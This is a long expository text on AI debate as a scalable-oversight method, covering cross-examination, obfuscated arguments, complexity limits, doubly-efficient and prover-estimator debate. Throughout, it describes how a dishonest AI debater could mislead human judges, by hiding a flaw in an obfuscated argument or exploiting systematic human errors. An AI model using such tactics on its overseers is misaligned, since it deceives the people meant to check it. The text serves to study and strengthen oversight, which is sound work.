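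Suppose Alice claims that three colours are enough for a map with 2^100 countries, which is too large for the judge to read a full colouring. In an ordinary debate, Bob could name two neighbouring countries, and Alice would make up two different colours for them. With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. If three colours are not enough and all the copies answer from one fixed colouring, some pair of neighbours must have the same colour, and Bob shows the judge the two matching answers. If the copies make up colours as they go along, Bob asks several of them about the same country until two disagree. When three colours are enough, an honest Alice can choose a correct colouring at the start, and all her copies will answer from it.

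However, Bob has to know which of the astronomically many borders to ask about. The theorem gives him unlimited computing power to find out, and no real debater has that. (When Brown-Cohen and colleagues write about cross-examination, they mean a different game, in which one debater carries out a computation and the other points to a single step for the judge to check.)

Bob also has to predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes expected AI debaters to be able to do this because they would be two copies of one model with shared internal activity. But the team suspected that the game has no stable best strategy, because a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of itself while still agreeing with its own saved copies.

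People cannot be copied, so the human debates needed a substitute. One was to replay the debate whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement. Another was to give each debater a teammate who had left the room. If Bob suspected that Alice had changed her story, her teammate would read the debate only up to the original statement and answer the same question. Bob's teammate would then guess which of the two answers came from Alice's teammate, and a correct guess would win the debate. A commenter pointed out that a team about to lose should always demand this test, because even a blind guess is right half the time.

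### Looping and overconfidence

In 2019 the team let the dishonest debater choose which claim the next round would be about, which made the test as hard as possible for the honest debater. If a randomly selected debater chooses each time instead, the dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it is their turn, and the debate never reaches a claim that the judge can understand. Barnes considered forced draws as serious as dishonest wins, since a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

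Under a later rule, a debater must give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If Bob knows where Alice's mistake is, he can do this several times to reach it, and he regains all the lost points when he wins. If Alice attacks a sound argument, she keeps losing points and never finds a mistake. The debate ends when neither debater is willing to give up points.

The team had to change the scoring to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and Bob gives it a probability of 98% while Alice gives it 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98 times out of 100. The team therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. With the logarithmic rule, Alice gains about 0.02 points on Bob whenever the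 claim is true and loses about 5.3 points when it is false. Over a hundred such claims, she gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

The team also let debaters give probabilities that depend on earlier answers. If Alice argues from two claims and Bob knows that exactly one of them is false, he can give the first a 50% chance of being true and say that the second is certainly false if the first is true. These probabilities describe his knowledge exactly, but he still does not know which claim to dispute.

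### The arguments that survived the rules

In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for volunteers who were good at physics, argument and deception. The volunteers would argue for wrong answers against trained honest debaters, and the judges would have five minutes to read the final round. Barnes expected an honest debater to win if they understood the answer and had practised a little. In December, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often create obfuscated arguments, and said they had no solution to this problem.

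An early sign of this had come in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water farther than the other. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure in the two pipes differs, so one jet goes farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but could not say which step was mistaken. The perpetual motion argument might have convinced a judge by itself. But the team wanted judges to decide based on one small claim rather than compare two whole arguments, which would be harder in fields the judge does not understand.

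Barnes and colleagues also described a numerical case. Suppose the debaters can count something exactly in small ranges but can only estimate it in large ones. Alice claims a total that is 16 too high and spreads the excess over 1,024 small ranges. When she splits the total in two, each half is about 8 too high, which is too small an error for Bob to detect with his estimate. Each further split roughly halves the error again. After ten splits Bob reaches a small range that he can count, and if each error adds 1, there is a 98% chance that Alice's figure for it is correct.

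Barnes and Christiano drew the dishonest arguments about the physics questions as trees, and published examples for the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the nodes below it are meant to support the dishonest one. In one tree, the dishonest answer "It speeds up" depends on two questions that the dishonest debater answers "yes", and more questions support each of these answers. Somewhere in the tree, either an answer does not follow from those below it or a dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find this mistake except to look at every node. At the early branches, they could not tell which half contained it.

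An ordinary mistake is much easier to dispute. Suppose the string winds around a fixed pole, and Alice says that the ball must speed up, as a spinning skater does when pulling in their arms. Bob can refute this by pointing out that the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion, so it turns the ball without speeding it up. His knowledge of physics gave him no such advantage in the published tree about the ball. A reader noticed that the honest debater gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

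The honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest case for a problem called "Switch", and it already had around 30 nodes. At the bottom of the tree, the two debaters barely disagreed. The largest difference was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. If "about 100%" means 99.9%, the logarithmic rule favours the honest answer only if the judge is about 99% sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask of a judge.

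The honest tree for the three icebergs had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. Barnes and Christiano admitted that the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to decide on the ninth node. The honest debater would have to rebuild that part around gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air, which neorich had overlooked. So a debater with the right answer could lose because of how they chose to explain it.

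The new rules do not help Bob against an obfuscated argument. Cross-examination catches Alice if she changes her story, but she can stick to one story if nobody can find the mistake in it. Payments help a debater who knows where the mistake is, and Bob does not. The scoring rule does not help either, because the judge can rarely tell 99.9% from 100%.

### How strong the evidence is

The team did not publish the number of debates, the win rates or the judges' accuracy, and did not say whether any set of rules reached the 90% target. Barnes also did not publish results from the contest announced in August. Barnes and Christiano judged for themselves that they could build such arguments for every question they studied, and another physicist might have found the flaws quickly.

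One reader asked whether the researchers had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. The answer was "Not systematically", with the hope that someone would do the experiment. According to the reply, the results would be hard to interpret, because AI systems might still be able to use this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it. So if physicists found most of the flaws, this would weaken the human examples but would not show that debates between AI systems are safe.

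The same reader wondered whether the problem was specific to physics, but the researchers had run no experiments that could answer this. In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, Rohin summarised the work for a newsletter in January 2021. He was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice and thought existing methods for making AI systems robust might deal with it. Someone replying to his draft asked how those methods would help.

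The evidence from ordinary, free-flowing debate is even weaker. Barnes and Christiano published a few examples of dishonest debaters using obfuscated arguments in this format, but found the benefit less obvious because free-flowing debate also lets a liar be vague, change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent.

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate begins. Bob could then quote any passage that lacked support, and Alice would have to point to the sentences that supported it. The researchers agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they would run debates in practice. But they had hoped that debate could also settle questions whose full arguments are far too long to write out.

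## What an honest expert with limited computation can prove

Barnes and Christiano concluded that questions with very long arguments are mostly out of reach for realistic debaters. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can essentially trust only claims in MA, the class in which Merlin sends one written witness and Arthur checks it using coin tosses. Roughly, an honest expert can prove only what someone with the same computing power could have written out in full and checked.

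### Where the limit comes from

Suppose a debate protocol works, and honest Alice needs only polynomial time once she has a written hint, such as a solution or a proof, while honest Bob needs only polynomial time and no hint. Then Merlin can send Arthur the hint, and Arthur can simulate the whole debate, playing both sides honestly and putting the judge's questions to the same human-judgement oracle. If the claim is true, the right hint makes his Alice win, because an honest Alice beats any Bob. If the claim is false, no hint helps, because an honest Bob beats any Alice, including one who works from a bogus hint. Apart from a small chance of error, which MA allows, this procedure meets the definition of MA, so the protocol can decide only problems in MA with access to that oracle. This limit does not apply to the theorem that debate reaches PSPACE, because there honest Bob may need unlimited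 computing power, and Arthur could not play his part.

Debate can still save the judge much of the work on problems in MA. Arthur has to do as much work as both debaters together, whereas a human judge may need to look at only a few steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these problems arguably the most important for safety, because they include the case where an AI system proposes a plan and writes a long argument that the plan will work.

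Barnes and Christiano had hoped for much more. They hoped that a trained system's internal representations would let it solve problems whose solutions are exponentially long in human terms, and that the debaters would unpack only the parts the judge needed to see. In the halving game, about 100 rounds are enough for a computation of 2^100 steps. But under the MA limit, a debater that can perform 10^15 steps can defend only arguments of about 10^15 steps, which 50 rounds already cover.

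People may still be able to use debate to check arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but these arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system. The exception is an argument that only a large number of flaws could overturn. If such an argument is wrong, it has many flaws, and the debaters can find one by picking branches at random.

### Knowing something and showing it

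Barnes and Christiano worry about the MA limit because experts know much more than they can write out, though they admit that complaining about such a generous limit may sound academic. An expert often has good reason to be 90% confident in an answer. It is much less common that the expert can write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports the answer with 90% confidence and that a layperson can check at every step.

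Length alone makes an argument difficult for a layperson to verify. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all hold, a layperson must be about 99.99% sure of each step to be 90% sure of the conclusion. If the layperson is only 99% sure of each step, the chance that they all hold is about 1 in 23,000.

Experts avoid most of these steps by using concepts learned from experience. Someone who has seen many huskies recognises one immediately. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes points out that it is probably much harder to explain in words how to recognise dog breeds than to teach someone with examples. A blind person following written instructions would have to go through the picture pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are before identifying ears or fur. For a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, this means millions of small calculations. A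 judge could check any one of them. But if Alice hides an error in one, Bob's ability to recognise a husky doesn't help him find the error, and he would have to redo the calculations.

The honest side can lose in two ways when the opponent's argument has nothing to do with the expert's concepts. Every argument a layperson could follow may be so long and unwieldy that the expert could not find an error in it either. Or one of these arguments may fit the expert's concepts, so that the expert would notice an error, but the expert cannot convince the judge that they would.

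This gap may be narrower for AI systems than for people. In the interview with Filan, Barnes suggested that people may discard their reasoning after using it because keeping it has not been very useful to them. Training through debate rewards a system for being able to explain its reasoning, so it might learn to reason in ways that it can explain. This could help with step-by-step reasoning, but it is less clear how it would help with a habit learned from a million examples that the system no longer remembers.

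For knowledge of this second kind, Barnes and Christiano worked on a different method, imitative generalisation. Suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A neural network may learn to answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is white, and then get huskies on grass wrong. Imitative generalisation instead searches for written instructions z that make this total as large as possible:

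log P(z) + the sum, over all labelled photographs, of log P(label | photograph, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions on their own. The second measures how well people who follow the instructions would predict the known labels. Models trained to imitate human answers estimate both. "White in the lower half" and "large, fluffy and rather like a wolf" predict the labels equally well, but people find the second instruction far more plausible, so it gets the higher total. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label new photographs.

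With this method, people assess a general rule once instead of following a separate argument for each photograph. However, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Instructions containing everything a vision system knows would be extremely long, and it is unclear how anyone would write such instructions for a subject like protein folding. An alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but then someone has to make sure the notes are true. Barnes also suggests using debate or amplification to help people work with very long instructions, so the method would partly depend on the techniques it is supposed to supplement.

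### A model with two oracles

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with the open question of whether honest debaters could have an efficient strategy even for computations too long to write out in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) describes a model for studying this question.

An AI system's computation may be too long for people to check in practice, even if the slowdown in converting it to a form they can check is only polynomial. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the work of an AI system are both computations, so every feasible AI computation should have a version of polynomial length that people can check in principle. But if t steps for the AI system become t^100 steps for people, then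 ten steps become 10^100.

The model therefore has two oracles. H represents human judgement. D represents the AI system's heuristics, the quick judgements it has learned to make, and both debaters can consult D. Each oracle responds to a question with "yes", "no" or "unknown". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H cannot. The model also assumes that people can reach D's answers slowly. For any question that D can answer, a program that consults only H can work out the same answer, in a number of steps that depends on the length of the question.

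Suppose Alice claims that a collection of 1,000 letters by the dead novelist contains no forgery. D can judge each letter at a glance, and a layperson could reach the same verdict by making 1,000 small comparisons of strokes and phrases. The full argument would have 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 steps. A two-level debate is much shorter:

1. Alice writes down a verdict for each of the 1,000 letters.
2. Bob picks one verdict that he disputes.
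3. Alice writes out the 1,000 comparisons that support this verdict.
4. Bob picks one comparison, and the judge checks it with at most one question to H.

Alice writes about 2,000 steps, and the judge checks one. Alice avoids even more work if there is a series of oracles, where each oracle's answers can be expanded into questions for a slightly weaker oracle. With k levels of t steps each, she writes about k × t steps instead of t^k. For five levels of 1,000 steps, that is 5,000 steps instead of 10^15.

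### What happens when the answer is "unknown"

This saving depends on Bob knowing which verdict to dispute. Suppose one of the letters is forged. Both debaters can sense this from the collection as a whole, but the forgery is good enough that D returns "unknown" for every individual letter. Alice still writes "genuine" 1,000 times, which takes her no effort, and only one of those verdicts is wrong.

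If Bob picks a letter at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the forgery. Even if the slow comparisons would expose it, he has to make them letter by letter until he finds it. This can take 1,000,000 steps, which is the work the two-level debate was supposed to avoid. If Alice had written out all the comparisons herself, Bob would not have had this disadvantage, because he could have checked each step with about as much effort as she spent writing it.

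The judge could stop Alice with a rule that she may write "genuine" only if D gave her that answer. But the judge cannot see what D answered, so Bob would have to show that Alice is claiming to know something she doesn't.

### Planting a problem with a known answer

The test with a fresh copy of Alice, in which Bob asks about a product of primes he chose himself, is an attempt to do this. Brown-Cohen and Irving add it to the recursive debate as an extra move. After Alice has written out her steps, Bob can either dispute one as before or make up a related question with a hidden solution and ask the copy.

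If the copy does not give the answer that Bob's solution supports, Bob may continue the debate on his own question, where he can prove that he is right. If the copy answers correctly, he has to dispute one of Alice's original steps. The second rule protects an honest Alice, who can answer such questions, from an opponent who just wants to change the subject.

In the letters example, Bob would have to forge a letter as good as the forgery in the collection and ask the copy whether it is genuine. If his forgery were clumsier, D would recognise it, the copy would answer correctly, and Bob would again have to choose among 1,000 letters without knowing which is forged.

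Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that Bob can plant a solution when he can still adjust part of the problem after choosing the solution. This works for a hash function if the target output may vary. It also works for the logic puzzles known as k-SAT, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula is true. A typical clause is "x or not y or z". Bob chooses the values first and then decides where to put the "nots". If he makes x, y and z all false, he cannot use the clause "x or y or z", but he can use "not x or y or z". If the task is to find a group of people in a large network who all know one another, he can choose the group first and then add the missing links.

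They also considered a method that would work for any problem of the form "find something that passes this test". Bob picks a candidate and runs the test. If the candidate passes, he asks the copy to find something that passes, and if it fails, he asks for something that fails. Either way, his candidate is already a solution. His questions would look like the real ones if every problem and its opposite came up about equally often, or at least if neither was vastly more common.

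However, the opposite of an easy problem can be extremely hard. Navigation software can determine almost instantly whether there is a route between two towns that is at most 500 km long and passes no junction twice, even on a map with many thousands of junctions. The opposite question is whether there is a route of more than 500 km that passes no junction twice. Answering this for any map and any distance requires finding the longest route, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. An honest Alice who finds short routes perfectly would fail Bob's test because she could not find long ones. The recipe would therefore require honest debaters to solve intractable problems, which is the assumption that the model was supposed to remove.

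### The same problem in amplification

Iterated amplification, another training method devised by Christiano, also splits hard questions into easier ones, but without a debate. A person first answers many small questions, and a model learns to imitate the answers. The person then answers a larger question by splitting it into parts, giving these to the model and combining the results. If the question is where to go on holiday, the parts might be about the climate, the price of flights and whether the passport is ready. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, and the person can use it to answer even larger questions. After many rounds, the latest model should answer as a huge team of people would if each handled one small part.

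In the interview with Filan, Barnes described debate and amplification as two ways to use the same tree of questions. Amplification imitates larger and larger pieces of the tree, while debate follows one path down it.

According to Barnes and Christiano, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model cannot answer. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks the model about 1,000 ranges, each equally likely to contain the factor. If the model answers "no factor" every time, it is right about 999 ranges and wrong about one, and the person who combines the answers wrongly concludes that the number is prime. If the person had instead split the Miller–Rabin test into single multiplications, the model could have done each one, and the final answer would have been correct.

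Both trees consist of small questions with plausible answers. Barnes and Christiano say that people cannot always tell a bad tree from a good one without expanding the whole tree. This can go wrong even if nobody lies, because the person may choose an unhelpful way to split the question. The person would notice the problem if the model answered "unknown", but a model trained to give the most likely answer will answer "no factor" for each range, since this is right 99.9% of the time.

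The physics experiments tested this problem only in debates, which are much easier for people to act out than amplification. Barnes explained to Filan that a tree with 30 questions would need 30 people, none of whom had seen the rest of the tree, while a debate about the same tree needs only two debaters and a judge. Barnes and Christiano planned a separate post on amplification, but a reader who later looked for it could not find it.

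## Doubly-efficient debate, in which the whole argument is written out

Obfuscation works in a recursive debate because Alice never has to write out most of her argument. The simplest remedy is to make her write it all out. Bob can then check every step himself and show the judge any that is wrong. The idea comes from research on how to check a computation that someone else's computer has performed.

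### Checking other people's computers

Volunteers for the SETI@home project use their home computers to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could report that a recording contains nothing without analysing it. The project could repeat the analysis, but then it would not need the volunteer. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *Delegating Computation*, use this example to motivate a new kind of interactive proof, in which checking takes far less time than computing and the honest prover needs only polynomial time. In earlier interactive proofs, the honest prover needed more than polynomial time even for easy problems. They call the polynomial-time prover a "muggle", after the people without magic in Harry Potter, to contrast it with the all-powerful Merlin.

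Their protocol saves the most work on computations that split well into parallel parts. The judge's time depends mainly on the input's length and the number of successive layers of operations, rather than on the total number of operations. But like sum-check, the protocol uses algebra that does not work when the computation queries a black box.

Adding a second server makes checking simpler. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the practice of giving each task to several volunteers and assuming that most answer correctly. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* that one honest server is enough. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Verde*. If two servers start the same program from the same state and report different results, they must first diverge at some step. The servers send the client short fingerprints of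 their memory at intermediate points, and the client finds the diverging step by binary search. For a program of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The client then runs only that step to see which server was wrong.

Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs, and Arun and colleagues adapted the method to the training of neural networks. In the neural network version, the client repeats only one operation from one training step. In total, the method takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, while a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much.

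A dishonest server cannot hide an error in such a dispute, because the honest server has run the whole program and has its own result for every step.

### What "doubly efficient" means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied this idea to debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which they posted in 2023 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. They define a debate protocol by a strategy for each honest debater and a procedure for the judge. It has three costs: the honest debaters' computing time, the judge's time, and the number of questions that the judge puts to the human-judgement oracle. The protocol decides a class of yes-or-no questions if it meets two conditions, where c is more than 1/2 and s is less than 1/2:

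- **Completeness:** If the answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c against any Bob.
- **Soundness:** If the answer is no, any Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob.

The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power in both conditions. In a doubly efficient protocol, the honest debater needs only polynomial time. The judge's time grows at most linearly with the length of the input and of a single question to the oracle. The number of oracle questions should ideally not depend on the length of the computation.

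A protocol that meets this definition makes it easier to tell the truth than to lie. This was an empirical hope in the 2018 debate proposal and is now a theorem, though only for the questions that the protocol covers.

### One wrong step

The debate is about a program, which here means a list of instructions in code or plain language. Some of the instructions may call for human judgement. Alice says that the program's answer is yes, and Bob says that it is no. They then proceed as follows:

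1. Alice writes out the full transcript, which contains the result of every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, she writes down what she predicts a person would say.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong and points to the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and carries out the step, asking a person at most one question. If Alice's entry is right, she wins. If not, Bob wins.

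In the toy process that multiplies by 3 and keeps the last two digits, suppose Alice writes 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 43, 19, 57, 71. Bob runs the process himself, gets 29 where she has 19, and names that step. If he named the next entry instead, which also differs from his own, the judge would find nothing wrong, because 57 does follow from 19. The first difference is always safe to name because every entry before it is correct.

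For a program of T steps, each honest debater needs time of order T log T. The factor of T comes from running the program, and the factor of log T, about 20 for a million steps, comes from keeping track of the current position in memory. The judge still checks only one step. This requires a rule that lets the judge jump to any place in the transcript without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this rule as part of cross-examination.

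The same protocol gives the later result that the judge needs only 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge reads 30 bits to identify the gate Bob named, one for the gate's output and two for its inputs. Their general model gives the debaters unlimited computing power, but this protocol only requires them to evaluate the circuit once.

The saving matters most in training, where two copies of a model debate each other many times. Training on a contract of 10,000 clauses takes no more human answers per debate than training on a contract of ten. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debates without people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

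### Why Alice cannot hide the flaw

Alice can build an obfuscated argument only if she can choose her own subclaims and assert them without showing how she established them. In this protocol, the program fixes the steps before the debate begins, and each step is small enough for the judge to check.

Suppose Alice again wants to defend the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime. If the program tries every possible factor, she has to write out about 10^308 divisions, which she cannot do. If the program is the Miller–Rabin test, the transcript is a few thousand multiplications, which Bob can easily repeat. Alice cannot write "there is no factor between 2 and X" as a single step, because neither a simple calculation nor a person's judgement could confirm it.

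The judge can now treat Bob's failure to name a false step as evidence that there isn't one. If Alice writes out all 1,024 leaves of the tree with one false leaf, in a form that Bob can check, he goes through them and shows the judge the false one. If he says there must be an error but doesn't name a step, he loses.

Bob can search Alice's transcript for a wrong step in about the time she takes to write it, so extra computing power does not help her. She could use it to find the most misleading transcript, but that transcript would still have only T steps, and Bob would still find the wrong step.

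Doubly-efficient debate saves the judge almost all of the work, but both debaters still have to go through the whole argument.

### When people disagree about a step

Refereed computing assumes that two honest servers get identical results at every step. Even arithmetic can break this assumption, because different chips may add the same numbers in different orders and round differently. Arun and colleagues had to write software that makes every chip use the same order. Human judgement can't be made consistent in this way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each question to the oracle as a question to a randomly chosen person, and every question has some probability of a "yes".

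Their example is the review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which someone has to judge whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. Suppose 75% of people would say a certain study has one. Bob cannot show that Alice is wrong whether she writes "flawed" or "not flawed". She could decide every borderline case in her own favour, for example by discarding studies that found no benefit from caffeine. Each decision would look defensible, but together they would rig the review. In 2018, Irving and colleagues warned about this weakness of the halving game.

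The new protocol takes these decisions away from Alice. For each judgement in the plan:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes, this study has a clear flaw". Here she should say 75%.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.82 and 0.57 add up to 1.39, which becomes 0.39.
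3. If the result is at most 0.75, the transcript records "flawed" and the study is left out. Otherwise it stays in.
4. If Bob thinks that the stated probability is wrong, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts the question to many people. If the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript decides the outcome. Neither debater can steer the random numbers alone, because as long as one of them picks a number at random, the fractional part of the sum of their numbers is also random, whatever the other picks. If the disputed step is an ordinary calculation in the plan, the judge carries it out without asking anyone.

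The theorem covers plans that reach the right answer at least two-thirds of the time when people make all the judgements. An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result raises the honest side's chance of winning to at least about 98%, but people may have to make up to 101 times as many judgements.

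### Small errors that add up

Bob can show that 75% is wrong if the true figure is 40%. He cannot easily show that it is wrong if the true figure is 74.9%. Alice could therefore misstate hundreds of probabilities very slightly, always in the direction that helps her. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the program is K-Lipschitz. This means that, if O is the real oracle and O′ is any other oracle, then for every input:

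|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any single question)

The probabilities on the left are those that the whole program answers "yes". If K is 5 and no stated probability is off by more than 0.1 percentage points, the final probability is off by less than 0.5 points.

The paper illustrates the condition with a poll. Suppose a program asks one randomly chosen person a question and reports the answer. The probability that it reports "yes" is the average of everyone's probability of saying "yes". Small errors in people's probabilities shift this average only slightly, so K is about 1. Now suppose the program asks 1,000 people and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If everyone is certain to say "no", the program never reports an odd number. If each person instead has a 0.1% chance of saying "yes", it reports an odd number about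 43% of the time, so K is at least 430.

The judge needs on the order of K^2 human answers, and the honest debaters need time on the order of K^2 × T log T. K is squared because measuring a share twice as precisely requires asking four times as many people. K can be as large as about T, but for large T the protocol saves human judgement only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a plan of a million steps, that means much less than 1,000.

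Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that any estimate of what people would say contains small errors. If such errors can overturn the outcome of a plan, it hardly makes sense to carry it out. This is convincing for the caffeine review, where one wrongly included study among forty would usually change the average only a little, but less so for the contracts that motivate their work. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if people approve all 1,000 of its clauses. If each approval goes from certain to 99.9% likely, the chance that all the clauses pass falls from 100% to about 37%. K is then at least 630, and its square is at least about 400 times the number of clauses. The protocol for certain judgements handles this contract easily, but the one for uncertain judgements would take more work than having people check every clause.

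### Twenty million opinions about one study

The theorem promises a constant number of human judgements when K is constant, but the constant in the published protocol is enormous. The protocol sets a number d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192 × d^2 × log 100 answers. The proof in the preprint by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires the natural logarithm. For K = 1, this gives:

192 × 150^2 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

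So if Bob disputes the judgement about a single caffeine study, the judge has to ask roughly 20 million people, or about 2 billion for K = 10. The numbers are this large because the protocol requires high precision. The judge rejects Alice's probability if it differs from the measured share by 1/(4d) or more, which is about 0.17 percentage points for K = 1.

The honest debaters have to be even more careful, because they must get every step right. For a plan of 1,000 steps with K = 1, each debater in the proof simulates about 50 million human answers per step. If a plan requires 500 human judgements, collecting all of them takes far fewer human answers than settling one dispute under these rules. With K = 1, the protocol saves human answers only when a plan requires more than 20 million of them.

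These constants come from a proof that was not optimized to make them small, so they do not estimate what a practical debate would need. Replacing the proof's sampling bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper textbook result, would reduce 20 million to about 3.3 million.

A computer-checked version of the proof, written in the formal proof language Lean 4, uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof shows that the protocol for uncertain judgements is correct. It counts only questions to the oracle as time and leaves out memory use. It also defines the Lipschitz condition for a fixed input, which makes the theorem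 slightly stronger.

The Lean version simplifies the coin flips too. In the code Irving posted, the protocol draws each random result using Alice's stated probability, so the debaters supply no random numbers. The computer has therefore checked that honest debaters win when the coins are fair, but not that the debaters can produce fair coins together.

### When the AI system proposes the plan

So far, someone has given the debaters a plan to follow. A researcher might instead ask only whether caffeine improves learning and let the AI system decide how to find out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this case by having Alice first write down a witness, which consists of a plan and a step-by-step argument that the plan is sound. The debate is then about a new program that checks that every step of the plan and the argument is clearly correct, and then carries out the plan.

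Suppose Alice's plan includes only studies that asked students how alert they felt. She justifies this by writing that alertness is a good measure of learning. Bob can dispute that sentence, and the judge then asks people whether it is clearly correct. If Alice predicted a yes but most people say no, she loses before anyone discusses the studies.

Bob only has to check Alice's plan, not find a better one. If no plan would pass the program's checks, he can run the program on whatever she proposes and name a wrong step. Alice's task may be much harder, because finding a good plan can take far longer than checking one. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has the witness, meaning a plan that passes the checks. It guarantees that she can defend such a plan, but not that she can find one. If she loses, the answer to the original question may still be yes, because another plan might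 have worked.

With a witness, the protocol for certain judgements covers every problem in NP with access to the human-judgement oracle. The protocol for uncertain judgements covers problems in MA whose checking program is K-Lipschitz. Debaters with feasible computing power can prove nothing beyond MA, and these results come close to that limit. The judge needs few human answers if K is small.

### What the debaters must be able to do

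All these protocols require a transcript that the debaters can feasibly write and that people could check if they had enough time, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues name as a key limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a case in which such a transcript would be about as long as all the model's training data. If Alice writes down only the outputs of her learned heuristics, obfuscation becomes possible again.

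The debaters also have to predict human judgement very accurately. In the protocol for certain judgements, an honest Alice loses if Bob finds a single wrong prediction. If she is right 99.9% of the time, a transcript with 10,000 judgements will contain about ten mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can make these predictions. They ask whether the theorems would still hold if the debaters had only an approximately correct oracle.

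The guarantees also depend on one debater being honest. Arun and colleagues note that if every server in a refereed computation is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's wrong answer. In a debate, if Alice's transcript contains an error and Bob does not report it, the judge never learns of it. Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols avoid this risk, but only under restrictions on the computation or the oracle.

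Even when both debaters predict human answers perfectly, those answers may be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as a problem for future work, since debaters could exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, also describes such errors as a weakness of debate. Suppose a caffeine study has a statistical flaw that only one reader in ten notices. Under the rules, an honest Alice has to give a 10% probability that a person will call the study flawed. If she says 100% because she knows the flaw is real, Bob can stop the debate and win.

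## Prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate defeats obfuscation by giving up recursion, so both debaters have to work through the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion and makes Bob's job easier. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

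Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published this protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. They compare Bob to someone reviewing a large change to a program. Reviewers often can't find the bug by reading the code, but they can tell which parts are likely to contain one and ask for tests of those parts. If the programmer has written tangled code that fails somewhere, and neither of them knows where, the reviewer can doubt every part a little. The programmer will then find it hard to show that any particular doubt is unreasonable.

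### The rules

Alice first answers the question, and Bob states the probability that her answer is right. A random draw then decides whether she gets a small starting reward. If Bob said 20%, she has a 20% chance of getting it. She also predicts whether his probability is too low, too high or about right. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can also say how they depend on one another, for example that exactly one of them is false.
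3. Together, these probabilities imply a probability for the current claim, which may differ from the one Bob gave it earlier. If it has moved in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If it has moved the other way, she loses the difference. If she predicted "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
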